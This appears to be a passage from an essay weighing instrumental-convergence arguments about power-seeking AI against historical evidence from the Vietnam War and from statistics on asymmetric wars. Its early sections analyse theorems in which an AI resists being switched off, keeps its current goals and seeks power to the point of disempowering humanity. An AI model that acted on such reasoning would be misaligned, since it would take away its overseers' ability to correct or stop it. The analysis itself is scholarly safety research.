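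Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect a very good outcome or seeking power has very large drawbacks. In a world with many powerful agents, seeking power is usually risky and can mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between a singleton and an agent with rivals, and it supports the claim that power is worth the drawbacks of seeking it mainly for a singleton.

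The same arithmetic counts against the no-limit claim. Going from 98% control to complete control is worth at most 0.02 to any agent in the example. The agent would take that last step if it required no sacrifice, but it has little reason to sacrifice anything for it. Tarsney's model has finitely many outcomes, so power in the model has a maximum. Endless acquisition makes sense only if the goal's best outcome keeps improving as resources grow, or if the sacrifice required falls as fast as the remaining benefit.

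None of these theorems shows that power for one agent means less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. The model doesn't include that competition, so it doesn't support the resource-advantage claim.

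### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also draws goals at random, but he finds no general tendency to acquire resources. The desires of his superintelligent agent, Sia, assign a score to every possible world, meaning every complete way the world could go. He assumes that every world has the same average score, that a score is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that the scores of different worlds are independent.

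He then proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer option A to option B as B to A. This holds even if A is "collect resources" and B is "don't". He also shows that with n options, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being her choice, provided that she can value worlds differently depending on what she did in them. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance.

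Gallow does find three tendencies. The first is that Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance, which he shows by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. An option that is certain to lead to one world has that world's score, which may be very high or very low. An option that leads to four equally likely worlds has the average of their scores, which varies only half as much. The second option is therefore less likely to be either the best or the worst of several.

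Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose changing them would certainly get her prize a, while keeping them would let her choose a or b. She changes them only if the one world she could reach by doing so scores higher than both worlds she could reach by keeping them. If all three scores come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

Third, Sia tends to choose options that allow her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are five prizes and nothing else matters to her, she waits on the first day unless the first prize is her favourite, so she waits four times out of five.

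Gallow argues that this needn't be a reason to acquire resources, because having more later choices is different from having more resources, or even from surviving. He gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up many more possible plans, so Sia is much more likely to play. Removing humans might also leave her with fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on her. Acquiring resources doesn't necessarily leave less to chance either.

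He also objects to the reply that acquiring resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. What counts as a downside for Sia depends on what she wants, so anyone who says the downsides are small is assuming something about her desires. If her desires could be anything, she might hate collecting matter. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's claim that the downsides shrink, if that claim is meant to cover every possible goal. The objection is weaker for an agent known to care only about a result, such as the number of paperclips, because that agent minds collecting matter only if doing so affects the result.

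Gallow and Tarsney disagree largely because they count different things as outcomes. In Tarsney's model, a red fence can be the same outcome whether or not the agent first bought more paint. In Gallow's main results, "red after buying paint" and "red without buying paint" are different worlds, and Sia's score for one is independent of her score for the other. The two options then have no outcomes in common, so neither inclusion nor interiority can rank them.

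Gallow separates the worlds because an agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to take a break to collect matter, and a model shouldn't rule that out. But treating the scores as independent is a much stronger assumption than this requires. An agent that cares mainly about results, such as having a red fence, will score the two worlds about equally. Gallow's model includes such agents, but their near-equal scores occur only as a rare coincidence.

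Another objection is that the decisions Gallow analyses never include acquiring a resource and using it later. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but the claim about resources concerns the first step of a plan. Suppose there are ten plans, each certain to lead to a different world, and nine of them begin by getting a particular tool. Nine agents in ten will then begin by getting the tool, because each plan is equally likely to be an agent's favourite.

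Gallow's finding about later choices already allows for this, so his theorems don't conflict with the objection. It is still disputed whether real resources usually open up more plans than they close. The tendency to leave less to chance can also favour resources. Suppose Sia can move from the 50% position over the fence to the 80% one without giving anything up. Even if her scores for all six worlds are drawn independently from the same bell curve, she moves about two times out of three, because the stronger position makes her choice of colour more reliable. This tendency is much weaker than the certainty Tarsney gets from interiority.

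Gallow's results therefore only slightly weaken the free-resource claim, at least for agents that care about outcomes and for resources that make their actions more effective. They weaken the worth-the-cost claim more, because Sia's desires may include any attitude towards the work of acquiring resources.

### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions a step that comes before any of this mathematics. Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Together, they imply that a superintelligent agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Sharadin accepts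 the first premise and asks what "promotes" means in the second.

The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. In Sharadin's counterexample, Artie has applied for a job that he will get only if he leaves the university alone, so doing nothing is the only way for him to get it.

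Comparing an action with not doing it fails too. Suppose writing to either the head of department or the dean would get Artie the job, and he would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head then makes no difference to his chances, even though it guarantees him the job.

A third possibility is to compare the chance of success just before and just after the action. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He has a 95% chance of getting it if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. Because he will probably publish regularly, his overall chance beforehand is about 91%. Sporadic publishing would lower that to 75%, so on this account it works against his goal, although it gives him a far better chance than never publishing.

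Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. For example, publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. On this view, the claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete without a stated alternative. Sharadin concludes that this undermines Bostrom's argument, and that a rival account, based on how well an action fits a goal, can't rescue it.

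Suppose an agent has to make thirty-two paperclips by noon. If it has no wire, fetching some promotes its goal compared with standing idle. If it already has enough wire and only just enough time, fetching more works against its goal compared with bending the wire it has. The statement "Fetching wire promotes making paperclips" could describe either situation because it leaves out the comparison.

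This is a good reason to reject a quick argument from "resources are useful" to "the agent should get more", but not to reject every version of instrumental convergence, because a defender can specify the alternative. Tarsney's theorems already do this by comparing two positions the agent could choose. The free-resource claim also includes a comparison, between the same agent with and without the resource. The worth-the-cost claim is more vulnerable to this objection, because its defenders have to show that acquiring resources beats the other things an agent could do with its time.

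### From useful to catastrophic

Even a proof that most agents would choose more resources might not show that they were dangerous. Thorstad finds three increasingly strong claims in arguments about power-seeking AI. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

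Goal Realization is close to the free-resource claim. Goal Pursuit needs something like the worth-the-cost claim, plus the assumption that the agent's other goals don't forbid the pursuit, as Thorstad's remark about robbing banks is meant to show. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about degree. Many people want more money, fewer would do serious harm to others to get it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. But this claim doesn't quite require the no-limit claim, because an agent with a large but finite use for resources could still take everything people depend on.

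Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that agents would try to disempower people. Resistance to being switched off would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it was trying. Also, "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

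His Dreamland example is an objection to counting reassignments of rewards. It replaces the single switched-off state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent there can move from any state to any other but can never leave, and all it does is something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reassignments favour entering it.

The two doors illustrate this. If A is the switched-off state, the agent avoids it in two-thirds of the reassignments. If a hundred Dreamland states replace A and nothing else changes, one of them gets the highest of the 102 rewards in 100 cases out of 102, so about 98% of reassignments now favour a harmless retirement.

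A defender of the theorem could accept the result, but would then have to accept that telling an AI about Dreamland is an easy way to make it safe. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would see counting one sheep as much like counting another, and so would value all the Dreamland states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks it gives up the original argument. If the number of Dreamland states doesn't matter, the number of states open to an agent that stays switched on may not matter either.

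The example is persuasive because it shows that "most goals" depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. The fence has the same problem. If the process treats scarlet and crimson as separate outcomes, half of all random agents, rather than a third, want some kind of red. Interiority avoids this problem because it gives every agent with a preference the stronger position, however many colours there are, but all-purpose resources fit it only approximately.

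Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little from reassignments about how any particular agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible person who robs old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more reassignments that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, he thinks a superintelligent AI that is reasonably trained and has some ability to learn morality is unlikely to end up with goals that favour disempowering people.

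That is itself a prediction about training, and the theorems can neither confirm nor refute it. Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. Tarsney thinks it would be more useful to know the probability that such an agent seeks power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. Calculating that probability would require well-founded assumptions about where the agent's goals come from and what it could lose.

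## The Vietnam War

The theorems about random goals leave out opponents, so we can't use them to judge how much resources help an agent when somebody is fighting back. In the Vietnam War, the poorer side got what it wanted even though the other side had several times its material power. A war with this kind of imbalance is called an asymmetric conflict.

After Vietnam won its independence from France, the Geneva Accords of 1954 divided the country at the 17th parallel until nationwide elections planned for 1956. The elections never took place, partly because the US government expected the communist leader Ho Chi Minh to win by a landslide. Ho set up a Soviet-backed state in the north, and the United States backed a dictator, Ngo Dinh Diem, in the south. Communist insurgents known as the Viet Cong then took up arms against the southern government. The incumbents, meaning the government or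 occupier that insurgents fight, were the South Vietnamese state and, from 1965, a large American army.

### The material balance

*Nation Building through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) puts the American deployment at around 200,000 troops in 1965 and over half a million at its peak in 1969. South Vietnam's own army fought alongside the Americans. Communist numbers are harder to estimate because many Viet Cong were part-time guerrillas who lived in their own villages and looked like civilians.

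The United States dominated the air war against the Viet Cong, who had no air force. Between 1965 and 1972, American aircraft flew 3.4 million combat missions over Southeast Asia, and the war used more than twice the tonnage of explosives dropped in the Second World War. Four times as much fell on South Vietnam, which the Americans were defending, as on the North. It came to about 500 pounds for every inhabitant. The US Department of Defense estimates that the war cost American taxpayers over $1 trillion.

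The Americans wanted a stable non-communist state that could survive without massive American help, and they didn't get it. The United States withdrew in January 1973, and in the spring of 1975 the North Vietnamese army conquered the South. The Vietnamese government estimates that more than 3 million people died between 1954 and 1975, over 2 million of them civilians.

The United States didn't use its nuclear weapons in Vietnam because doing so risked a total war with the Soviet Union or China. But the resources it did use were far greater than those of its opponents, so the war is still a counterexample to the resource-advantage claim.

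### Trading space for time

The Vietnamese communists expected to be the weaker side for most of the war and had a doctrine for it, which Mao Zedong had set out in *On Protracted War* in 1938. Four years earlier, China's Nationalist army had driven his Red Army out of the south-east on a retreat of more than 5,000 miles, and by 1938 Japan had invaded and was beating the Nationalists. According to *How the Weak Can Win*, a primer on the doctrine, Mao started from the premise that the Red Army would lose any short war, so it had to prolong the war.

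Mao expected such a war to begin with a retreat. The enemy attacks, and the Red Army gives ground, raiding the enemy's flanks and leaving organisers behind to set up guerrilla bands. As the enemy's supply lines lengthen, its advance slows to a stalemate. The enemy now has more territory than it can police. Guerrillas wear down its forces, capture its weapons and send recruits to the Red Army's mountain bases. Once the Red Army is strong enough, it launches a conventional counter-offensive to retake the lost territory.

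Space and time are both on Omohundro's list of resources. Mao gave up space to gain time, which he planned to use to collect rifles, recruits and foreign support. His plan still depended on acquiring resources, though in an unusual order.

Time is an unusual resource to win, though, because a delay gives both armies the same amount of it. Delay helps one side only if it hurts the other more. Mao thought it would hurt the enemy more, because a steady trickle of casualties and defeats would weaken the enemy's will to fight.

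Mao hardly got to test the idea. The Nationalists did most of the fighting against Japan, and the United States defeated Japan elsewhere. When the Chinese civil war resumed, the Nationalists were exhausted, and Mao, with Soviet support, could go almost straight to the counter-offensive.

Võ Nguyên Giáp, the main architect of Vietnamese strategy against both France and the United States, had much less space to give up. Vietnam is about 4% the size of China, and nearly all of it lies within 200 miles of the coast. His forces had no mountains that the enemy couldn't reach, so they hid among the population, and winning over villagers mattered as much to him as fighting. Villagers with light weapons and little training served as local guerrillas, and Giáp expected them to die in large numbers. Experienced survivors moved up into full-time regional units, and a regular army waited in the North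 for the conventional phase.

Giáp also had no way to attack France or the United States on their own soil, and doing so would probably have made their people more willing to fight. He could win only if each country decided to leave Vietnam.

His colleague Lê Duẩn, who led the Communist Party from 1960, was less patient. In 1964 he tried to skip to the conventional phase and nearly overran the South, which brought the Americans fully into the war. He tried again with the Tet Offensive of 1968, which nearly destroyed the Viet Cong, and again in 1972, when American aircraft smashed his exposed forces. Each time, the communists went back to guerrilla fighting and rebuilt. Under Giáp's version of the doctrine, they could survive defeats like these as long as new recruits replaced the dead.

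### What each side stood to lose

The doctrine depends on the richer side tiring first, and Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, tried to explain why it would. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. After 1946, it sent nearly 200,000 troops and lost. Colonial armies had won easily in the nineteenth century when their opponents fought them in the open. The Vietnamese refused to do that, but Mack thought this explained only why they hadn't lost, not why the other side gave up.

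Mack argues that the war was total for the insurgents, who had a foreign army in their country, but limited for the outside power, whose survival was never in question because the insurgents couldn't invade France or America. Weapons come before everything else in a total war, but in a limited one they compete with welfare programmes, low taxes and politicians' careers. The longer a limited war lasts, the more people at home object to the sacrifice. Soldiers also become less willing to risk their lives, and Mack points to the mutinies, desertions and murders of officers in the last years of the American war.

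Suppose each side gives up once its losses reach what victory is worth to it. In this invented example, victory is worth 10 to the outside power and 100 to the insurgents. The outside power loses 1 a year and the insurgents lose 5, but the outside power gives up first, after ten years, because the insurgents can last twenty. If the outside power doubles its effort, yearly losses rise to 2 for it and 8 for the insurgents. It is then defeated after five years instead of ten, because the insurgents can still last twelve and a half.

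Mack reads the history roughly as follows. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the French lost a battle that involved only 3% of their forces in Indochina, but the defeat destroyed their government's ability to continue the war. The Tet Offensive was a military disaster for the communists, but it shocked Americans, whose leaders had told them that the enemy was nearly beaten. President Johnson decided not to stand for re-election. The generals asked for another 200,000 men and, for the first time, Washington refused a request for more resources, even though the military situation had worsened. By Mack's estimate, American troops in Vietnam at the height of the ground war made up less than 0.25% of the US population. Mack argues that the political limit on using more resources was as real as if those resources had not existed.

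The resource-advantage claim is interesting only if it is about physical resources, and the communists had far fewer of those. A defender of the claim could count political will as a resource too and say the communists had more of it, but that would make the claim true by definition, since we could say of any loser that it lacked will.

Mack's own theory risks a similar circularity. If we learn how much a war mattered to a country only by seeing when it quit, the theory can't fail. He partly avoids this by asking whether the insurgents could invade, which anyone can check beforehand. But he allows that strong interests short of survival can also keep an outside power fighting, as when the Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Such interests are harder to measure in advance than the threat of invasion.

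Democracies had lost most of these wars, but Mack expected dictatorships to face the same pressure inside their ruling elites. Before his article appeared, a coup in Portugal opened the way to withdrawal from its African colonies. He also thought a British withdrawal from Northern Ireland was increasingly likely, but it never happened. Mack seems right that low stakes make a rich country more likely to withdraw, but his claim that the balance of political forces will "inevitably" shift against the war is too strong.

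### Firing at people nobody can see

Mack assumed that the guerrillas would survive. In *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), the American defence analyst Seymour Deitchman had studied how a small force can survive and even win a firefight. He adapted equations for battle losses that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester had proposed during the First World War.

Suppose 100 guerrillas fight 1,000 regular soldiers in an open field where everyone can see everyone else, and each fighter hits an enemy on average once every ten hours. Under Lanchester's equations, the guerrillas are all dead after about an hour, and the regulars have lost five men. A force's strength in this kind of battle grows with the square of its numbers, so the guerrillas would have to shoot a hundred times as well as the regulars to have an even chance.

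Now let the guerrillas hide. They can still see the regulars and aim at them, so the regulars' losses depend only on how many guerrillas are shooting. The regulars can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. Their fire hits more people when more regulars are shooting, but also when there are more guerrillas around to hit by chance. With R regulars and G guerrillas, the losses per hour are

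dR/dt = −rG and dG/dt = −gRG,

where r is the number of regulars each guerrilla hits per hour, and g is the rate at which one regular's fire hits any particular guerrilla. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dG/dR = gR/r, which means that rG − gR²/2 stays the same throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, the regulars run out first. The guerrillas therefore win if

2rG > gR².

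With 1,000 regulars, 100 guerrillas and r = 0.1, the left side is 20 and the right side is a million times g. The guerrillas win if g is below 0.00002.

| g | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Guerrillas win, with 50 left |
| 0.00002 | The two sides wear each other down to nothing |
| 0.00004 | Regulars win, with about 707 left |

The size of the hiding place matters because the same fire does less damage when spread over a larger area. Doubling the area halves g, which helps the guerrillas as much as doubling their numbers would, so forest can take the place of fighters in this model.

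Numbers still matter a lot. The regulars can offset a doubling of the forest with about 41% more troops, because R is squared. Every extra fighter helps the side that gets him, so the model supports the free-resource claim while showing how the smaller side can win. Deitchman concluded that regulars could win with the right weapons, tactics and group sizes, but that it would be extremely hard unless they heavily outnumbered the guerrillas.

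The equations describe a firefight in which nobody retreats or joins in. *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, a 1968 paper, added supporting weapons and morale but warned that such models can't predict how an insurgency will end.

In the model, using bigger explosives can leave the regulars worse off if it also creates more guerrillas. A bomb covers more ground than a rifle, so it raises g, which helps the regulars. But suppose g rises from 0.00001 to 0.000015 and the bombs also kill enough villagers to double the number of guerrillas from 100 to 200. Before the bombing, 2rG was twice gR². Afterwards, it is about 2.7 times gR². Evidence from the war would be needed to establish whether bombing in Vietnam drove people to the Viet Cong on anything like this scale.

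### Hamlets either side of a threshold

General William Westmoreland, the American commander, expected firepower to reduce the enemy's forces and destroy their morale. Sceptics thought the bombs would hit civilians and win recruits for the Viet Cong. Comparing bombed villages with unbombed ones can't show who was right, because planners sent bombers where the insurgency was already strong.

Dell and Querubin used archival records to get around this problem. From 1969, American advisers answered 169 questions about conditions in each hamlet. A computer turned most of the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to the nearest whole number, and combined them into a single security grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Planners used the grade as one factor in deciding where to bomb. Because 4.4999 was rounded to 4 and 4.5001 to 5, two nearly identical hamlets could get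 different grades. The computer never printed the unrounded scores, so officials could hardly have moved a hamlet across a rounding threshold on purpose. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores from old data tapes and uncatalogued documents.

They compared about 12,000 hamlets close to a threshold. In the quarter after the grading, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below the line than for those just above it. The average was 28%. Hamlets on either side had looked similar beforehand. During a trial in 1969, when the computer produced grades but planners didn't receive them, falling below the line made no difference to the bombing. This is good evidence that the rounding caused the extra strikes, rather than differences between the hamlets.

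The bombing set back the American aim. The table gives the estimated effect of moving from no strikes to the average level of strikes over the rest of the American war.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong are present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
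| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts are filled | 84% | −21 |
| Children have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |

The guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so fighters arriving from elsewhere can't fully explain the increase. There was little sign that bombing one village frightened its neighbours into opposing the Viet Cong. Bombing also led to more bombing, because it worsened a village's security and so lowered its next grade. The economic damage seems to have been smaller and slower than the damage to security, which suggests that anger produced more recruits than poverty did, although the economic data are poor.

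The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Falling below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by only 4.4 points over the rest of the war, and the figure in the table is this effect scaled up about sixfold. The margin of error for guerrilla squads ranges from about 5 to 49 points, and the effect on attacks isn't significant at the 5% level. But nearly all the results point in the same direction, as do opinion surveys that Vietnamese interviewers carried out separately.

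The study's comparison also covers only strikes ordered on thin information, which may have been the least useful ones. Planners who had detailed intelligence about a valuable target would have bombed it whatever its grade. Firepower also doesn't always backfire. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall's 2009 research on Chechnya, where insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled.

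A separate comparison is between hamlets on either side of a military boundary. The US Army relied on firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other stationed small units in villages and put more effort into schools, roads and medical care. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there had a better opinion of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. The Army and the Marines may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the rounding, but it fits the same pattern.

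### Soviet and Chinese weapons, and the end of the war

The British historian Eric Hobsbawm, writing in New Left Review during the war, argued that guerrilla methods more than offset industrial power. He dismissed the importance of foreign supplies as Pentagon folklore, because guerrillas capture, buy or steal much of their equipment from the other side. That may be true of the early Viet Cong, but the North Vietnamese army that finished the war relied on the Soviet Union and China for tanks, heavy guns and anti-aircraft missiles, which North Vietnam couldn't build. The Soviets also watched for American bombers heading towards Viet Cong headquarters and passed on warnings.

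With this help, the communists were much better supplied than the image of peasants with rifles suggests. The aid narrowed the gap, but the United States still used far more resources.

The way the war ended is a bigger problem for treating it as a victory of the weak over the strong. In March and April 1975, regular North Vietnamese divisions with tanks and artillery, not guerrillas, beat the South Vietnamese army in open battle and took Saigon within about eight weeks. Hobsbawm had expected something like this, since he wrote that guerrillas become an ordinary army in the last phase. Small Wars Journal's *The Principles of Destruction in Irregular Warfare* (2012) goes further. It examines three famous insurgents, including Mao, and argues that irregular fighters usually have to destroy the enemy's forces, although exhausting the enemy politically sometimes works instead.

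The Vietnamese communists exhausted the Americans, who could go home, and then destroyed the South Vietnamese army. Mack's theory explains only the American departure. Once the Americans had left, both remaining sides were fighting for survival, so neither had a reason to give up first, and military force decided the war.

North Vietnam had also sent regular forces into the open in 1972, but American aircraft bombed them heavily and the offensive failed. In 1975 the United States did not bomb them, and Congress had cut the aid that kept the South supplied with fuel and ammunition. South Vietnam's leadership and morale had also weakened by then, so airpower can't explain the whole difference. Still, American firepower seems to have worked well against forces in the open, and its withdrawal seems to have helped decide the war.

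### Which readings the war damages

The war counts most against the resource-advantage claim. The United States used far more of nearly every physical resource than its opponents for eight years, and the state it was defending no longer exists. The war is consistent with a weaker claim, that resources help a side win if it can use them against the enemy and is willing to keep doing so. This version fits the events of 1972 and 1975 as well as the years of guerrilla fighting. Vietnam is only one war, so it can't show how often the side with more resources loses.

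The communists' behaviour supports the free-resource claim. They captured weapons, recruited wherever they could and took what the Soviet Union and China would give them. Nothing in their doctrine said that poverty was an advantage in itself.

American bombing is a harder case for that claim. An army that knows what its bombs do can leave the extra ones in storage, but American commanders were wrong about what their bombs did, and having plenty of them made the commanders less careful. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions before assigning an aircraft to a target. As the air war grew, the military streamlined the process so that planners could assign large numbers of flights. An agent with a mistaken theory may do worse with more resources. The formal argument for the free-resource claim doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent picks its best plan.

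The war also shows how the claim that resources are worth the effort and risk of acquiring them can fail for an agent with rivals. Lê Duẩn's 1964 offensive gained ground and nearly won the South, but the United States responded with an army that grew to half a million. He would probably have done better to take less. Mao was willing to give up territory for the same reason, since he would have lost his army by holding it. But neither man stopped seeking resources, and each movement eventually took its whole country, so the war is stronger evidence against seizing resources at the wrong time than against acquiring them at all.

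In 1968 Washington refused to send another 200,000 men to Vietnam, much as the chess robot stopped at two computers. The country had the men and the generals had a use for them, but sending them would have done too much political damage at home. The refusal is a counterexample to the no-limit claim about all agents. It doesn't refute Bostrom's version, because his singleton has no voters or enemies.

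## Two hundred wars between unequal sides, 1800 to 2003

Vietnam could be a rare exception, so finding out how often the side with more resources loses requires counting many wars. The American political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft did this in a 2001 paper, *How the Weak Win Wars*, which covered unequal wars from 1800 to 1998. His 2005 book of the same name extends the count to 2003 and includes 200 wars, most of them from Correlates of War, a database that political scientists have built up over decades.

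To measure a side's strength, he multiplied its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as asymmetric if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's, which is the same as a ratio of at least ten to one before halving. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had about 19 million and 256,000. Even after halving, the American figure was about fifty times North Vietnam's.

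A ten-to-one ratio is less lopsided than it sounds, because the formula multiplies population by number of soldiers. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy qualifies. The formula also leaves out wealth and the quality of weapons. Arreguín-Toft admits that it is crude, but records of national output don't go back far enough to replace it.

A more serious problem for testing the resource-advantage claim is that the formula measures the resources a state had rather than those it sent to the war. A great power that sends 5,000 men to a distant colony scores as highly as one that sends half a million, and halving makes the same rough allowance for both.

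### Who won

The strong side won 143 of the 200 wars (71.5%) and the weak side won 57 (28.5%). These results show the tendency that the resource-advantage claim describes. But if material strength alone decided wars, sides this much stronger should hardly ever have lost.

Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. The book's two percentages add up to 100, so it has no separate category for draws either. This method suits a claim about who gets their way, since an army stuck in a stalemate hasn't got its way, but it also means that some of the 57 weak "winners" may only have survived.

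### Opposite approaches

Arreguín-Toft argues that the weak sometimes win because they can sidestep the strong by fighting a different kind of war. He divides strategies into direct ones, which attack the enemy's armed forces to destroy its ability to fight, and indirect ones, which try to destroy its will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is what he calls barbarism, which includes murdering civilians, holding them in concentration camps, and continuing to bomb them after the bombing has proved militarily useless.

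When both sides use the same approach, nothing protects the weak side from the strong side's greater power, so the weak side should lose quickly. When they use opposite approaches, the strong side's power mostly misses its target. The war drags on, and the strong side's public or ruling elite tires of it, as Mack described.

Russia's war against the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, from 1830 to 1859, is one of his examples of the strong side adapting. Chechen fighters attacked Russian columns in thick beech forest and vanished before the Russians could respond. In Deitchman's equations for a guerrilla firefight, such cover can make up for having fewer fighters. The Russians then cut down thousands of trees, brought heavy artillery up to the mountain strongholds and destroyed them.

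In the 2001 data, the strong side won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of wars in which they used opposite approaches. Same-approach wars lasted 2.7 years on average, and opposite-approach wars lasted 4.9 years.

These percentages make the theory look more powerful than it is, because opposite approaches were rare. Arreguín-Toft's figures for each half-century imply only about 22 such wars out of 170, of which the weak side won about 14. The weak side also won roughly 35 of the 148 or so wars with matching approaches, which it should have lost according to the theory. Opposite approaches therefore made an upset much more likely, but most upsets happened without them.

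A side's approach is also hard to classify in a war that lasted years. When strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft used the last pair of opposing strategies. He counts the South African War of 1899–1902 as a same-approach war because it ended with Boer guerrillas facing British concentration camps. But a losing side has a reason to change its strategy, so the last pair may partly result from how the war was going. He accepts that his figures show a correlation rather than a cause, and that many colonial wars left no record of the forces or strategies used.

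### The decline of the strong side

The stronger side won much less often as time went on. The last column of the table comes from the 2001 article, which covers slightly fewer wars.

| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side | Fought with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

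In the last period, the strong side won no more than half the wars. The drop between the last two rows is only seven wars and could be due to chance, but the drop across the whole table is much too large to be.

Arreguín-Toft thinks armies copied whatever had recently worked. After the Second World War, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union prepared for fast tank warfare against one another. Insurgents in Algeria, Cuba, Malaya and elsewhere copied Mao. When these two kinds of force fought each other, they used opposite approaches.

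The share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches, shown in the table's last column, rose too little to explain most of the decline in strong sides' success. If strong sides always won 76% of same-approach wars and 37% of the others, the rise from 5.9% to 22.2% would have lowered their overall success rate from about 74% to about 67%, but it actually fell by 39 points.

### Armies that stopped talking to villagers

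Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, looked for the cause in the armies. They collected 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 in which the rebels fought mainly as guerrillas and there were at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 on each side. They counted an incumbent as winning if it destroyed the insurgents or conceded nothing, drawing if it met some of their demands, and losing if it gave them nearly everything.

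Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War and 40% afterwards. Other states won 80% before and 33% afterwards. Because the other states' win rate fell just as sharply, something peculiar to great powers can't explain the decline.

Lyall and Wilson think motor vehicles are the reason. A nineteenth-century army bought, requisitioned or looted most of its food and fodder from the people around it. This was often brutal, but soldiers who had to find supplies in every village learned who lived there, who was feuding with whom, and who might inform on the rebels. A modern army brings in its fuel and spare parts from far away and lives on large, isolated bases. Many of its soldiers drive or repair machines, so fewer are left to patrol on foot. The army therefore lacks the local knowledge to tell insurgents from bystanders, a problem Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation".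 It hurts both groups, and the bystanders turn to the insurgents for safety.

To test the idea, they divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of armoured vehicles in the year before the war. The least mechanised quarter had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised quarter had 108 or fewer. Using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, they estimate that in wars since 1918, moving from the least to the most mechanised group cuts an incumbent's chance of victory by 50%, with a very wide margin of error, from 7% to 89%. More mechanised armies also did worse than less mechanised ones within the same decade, which makes it harder to attribute the result to other changes that came with the twentieth century.

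After 1945, incumbents that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while other incumbents won 41 of 103. This difference may overstate any harm the helicopters did, since a government is more likely to send them to a war that is already going badly.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004, so the government, the enemy and the period were the same. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers for each armoured vehicle, while the 101st Air Assault Division had 68 for each of its vehicles, most of them unarmoured. The 101st, with 20,000 soldiers, sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot. The task force that included the 4th had 35,000 soldiers and averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. One soldier from the 101st said that "it's impossible to conduct 'eye/hand' contact at 20-30 miles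 an hour". The 101st learned more about the people in its area, and Lyall and Wilson judged that it did better against the insurgents. But they call the comparison only suggestive. The 4th's area included Saddam Hussein's birthplace, and some of the evidence comes from a survey of only 25 soldiers and marines.

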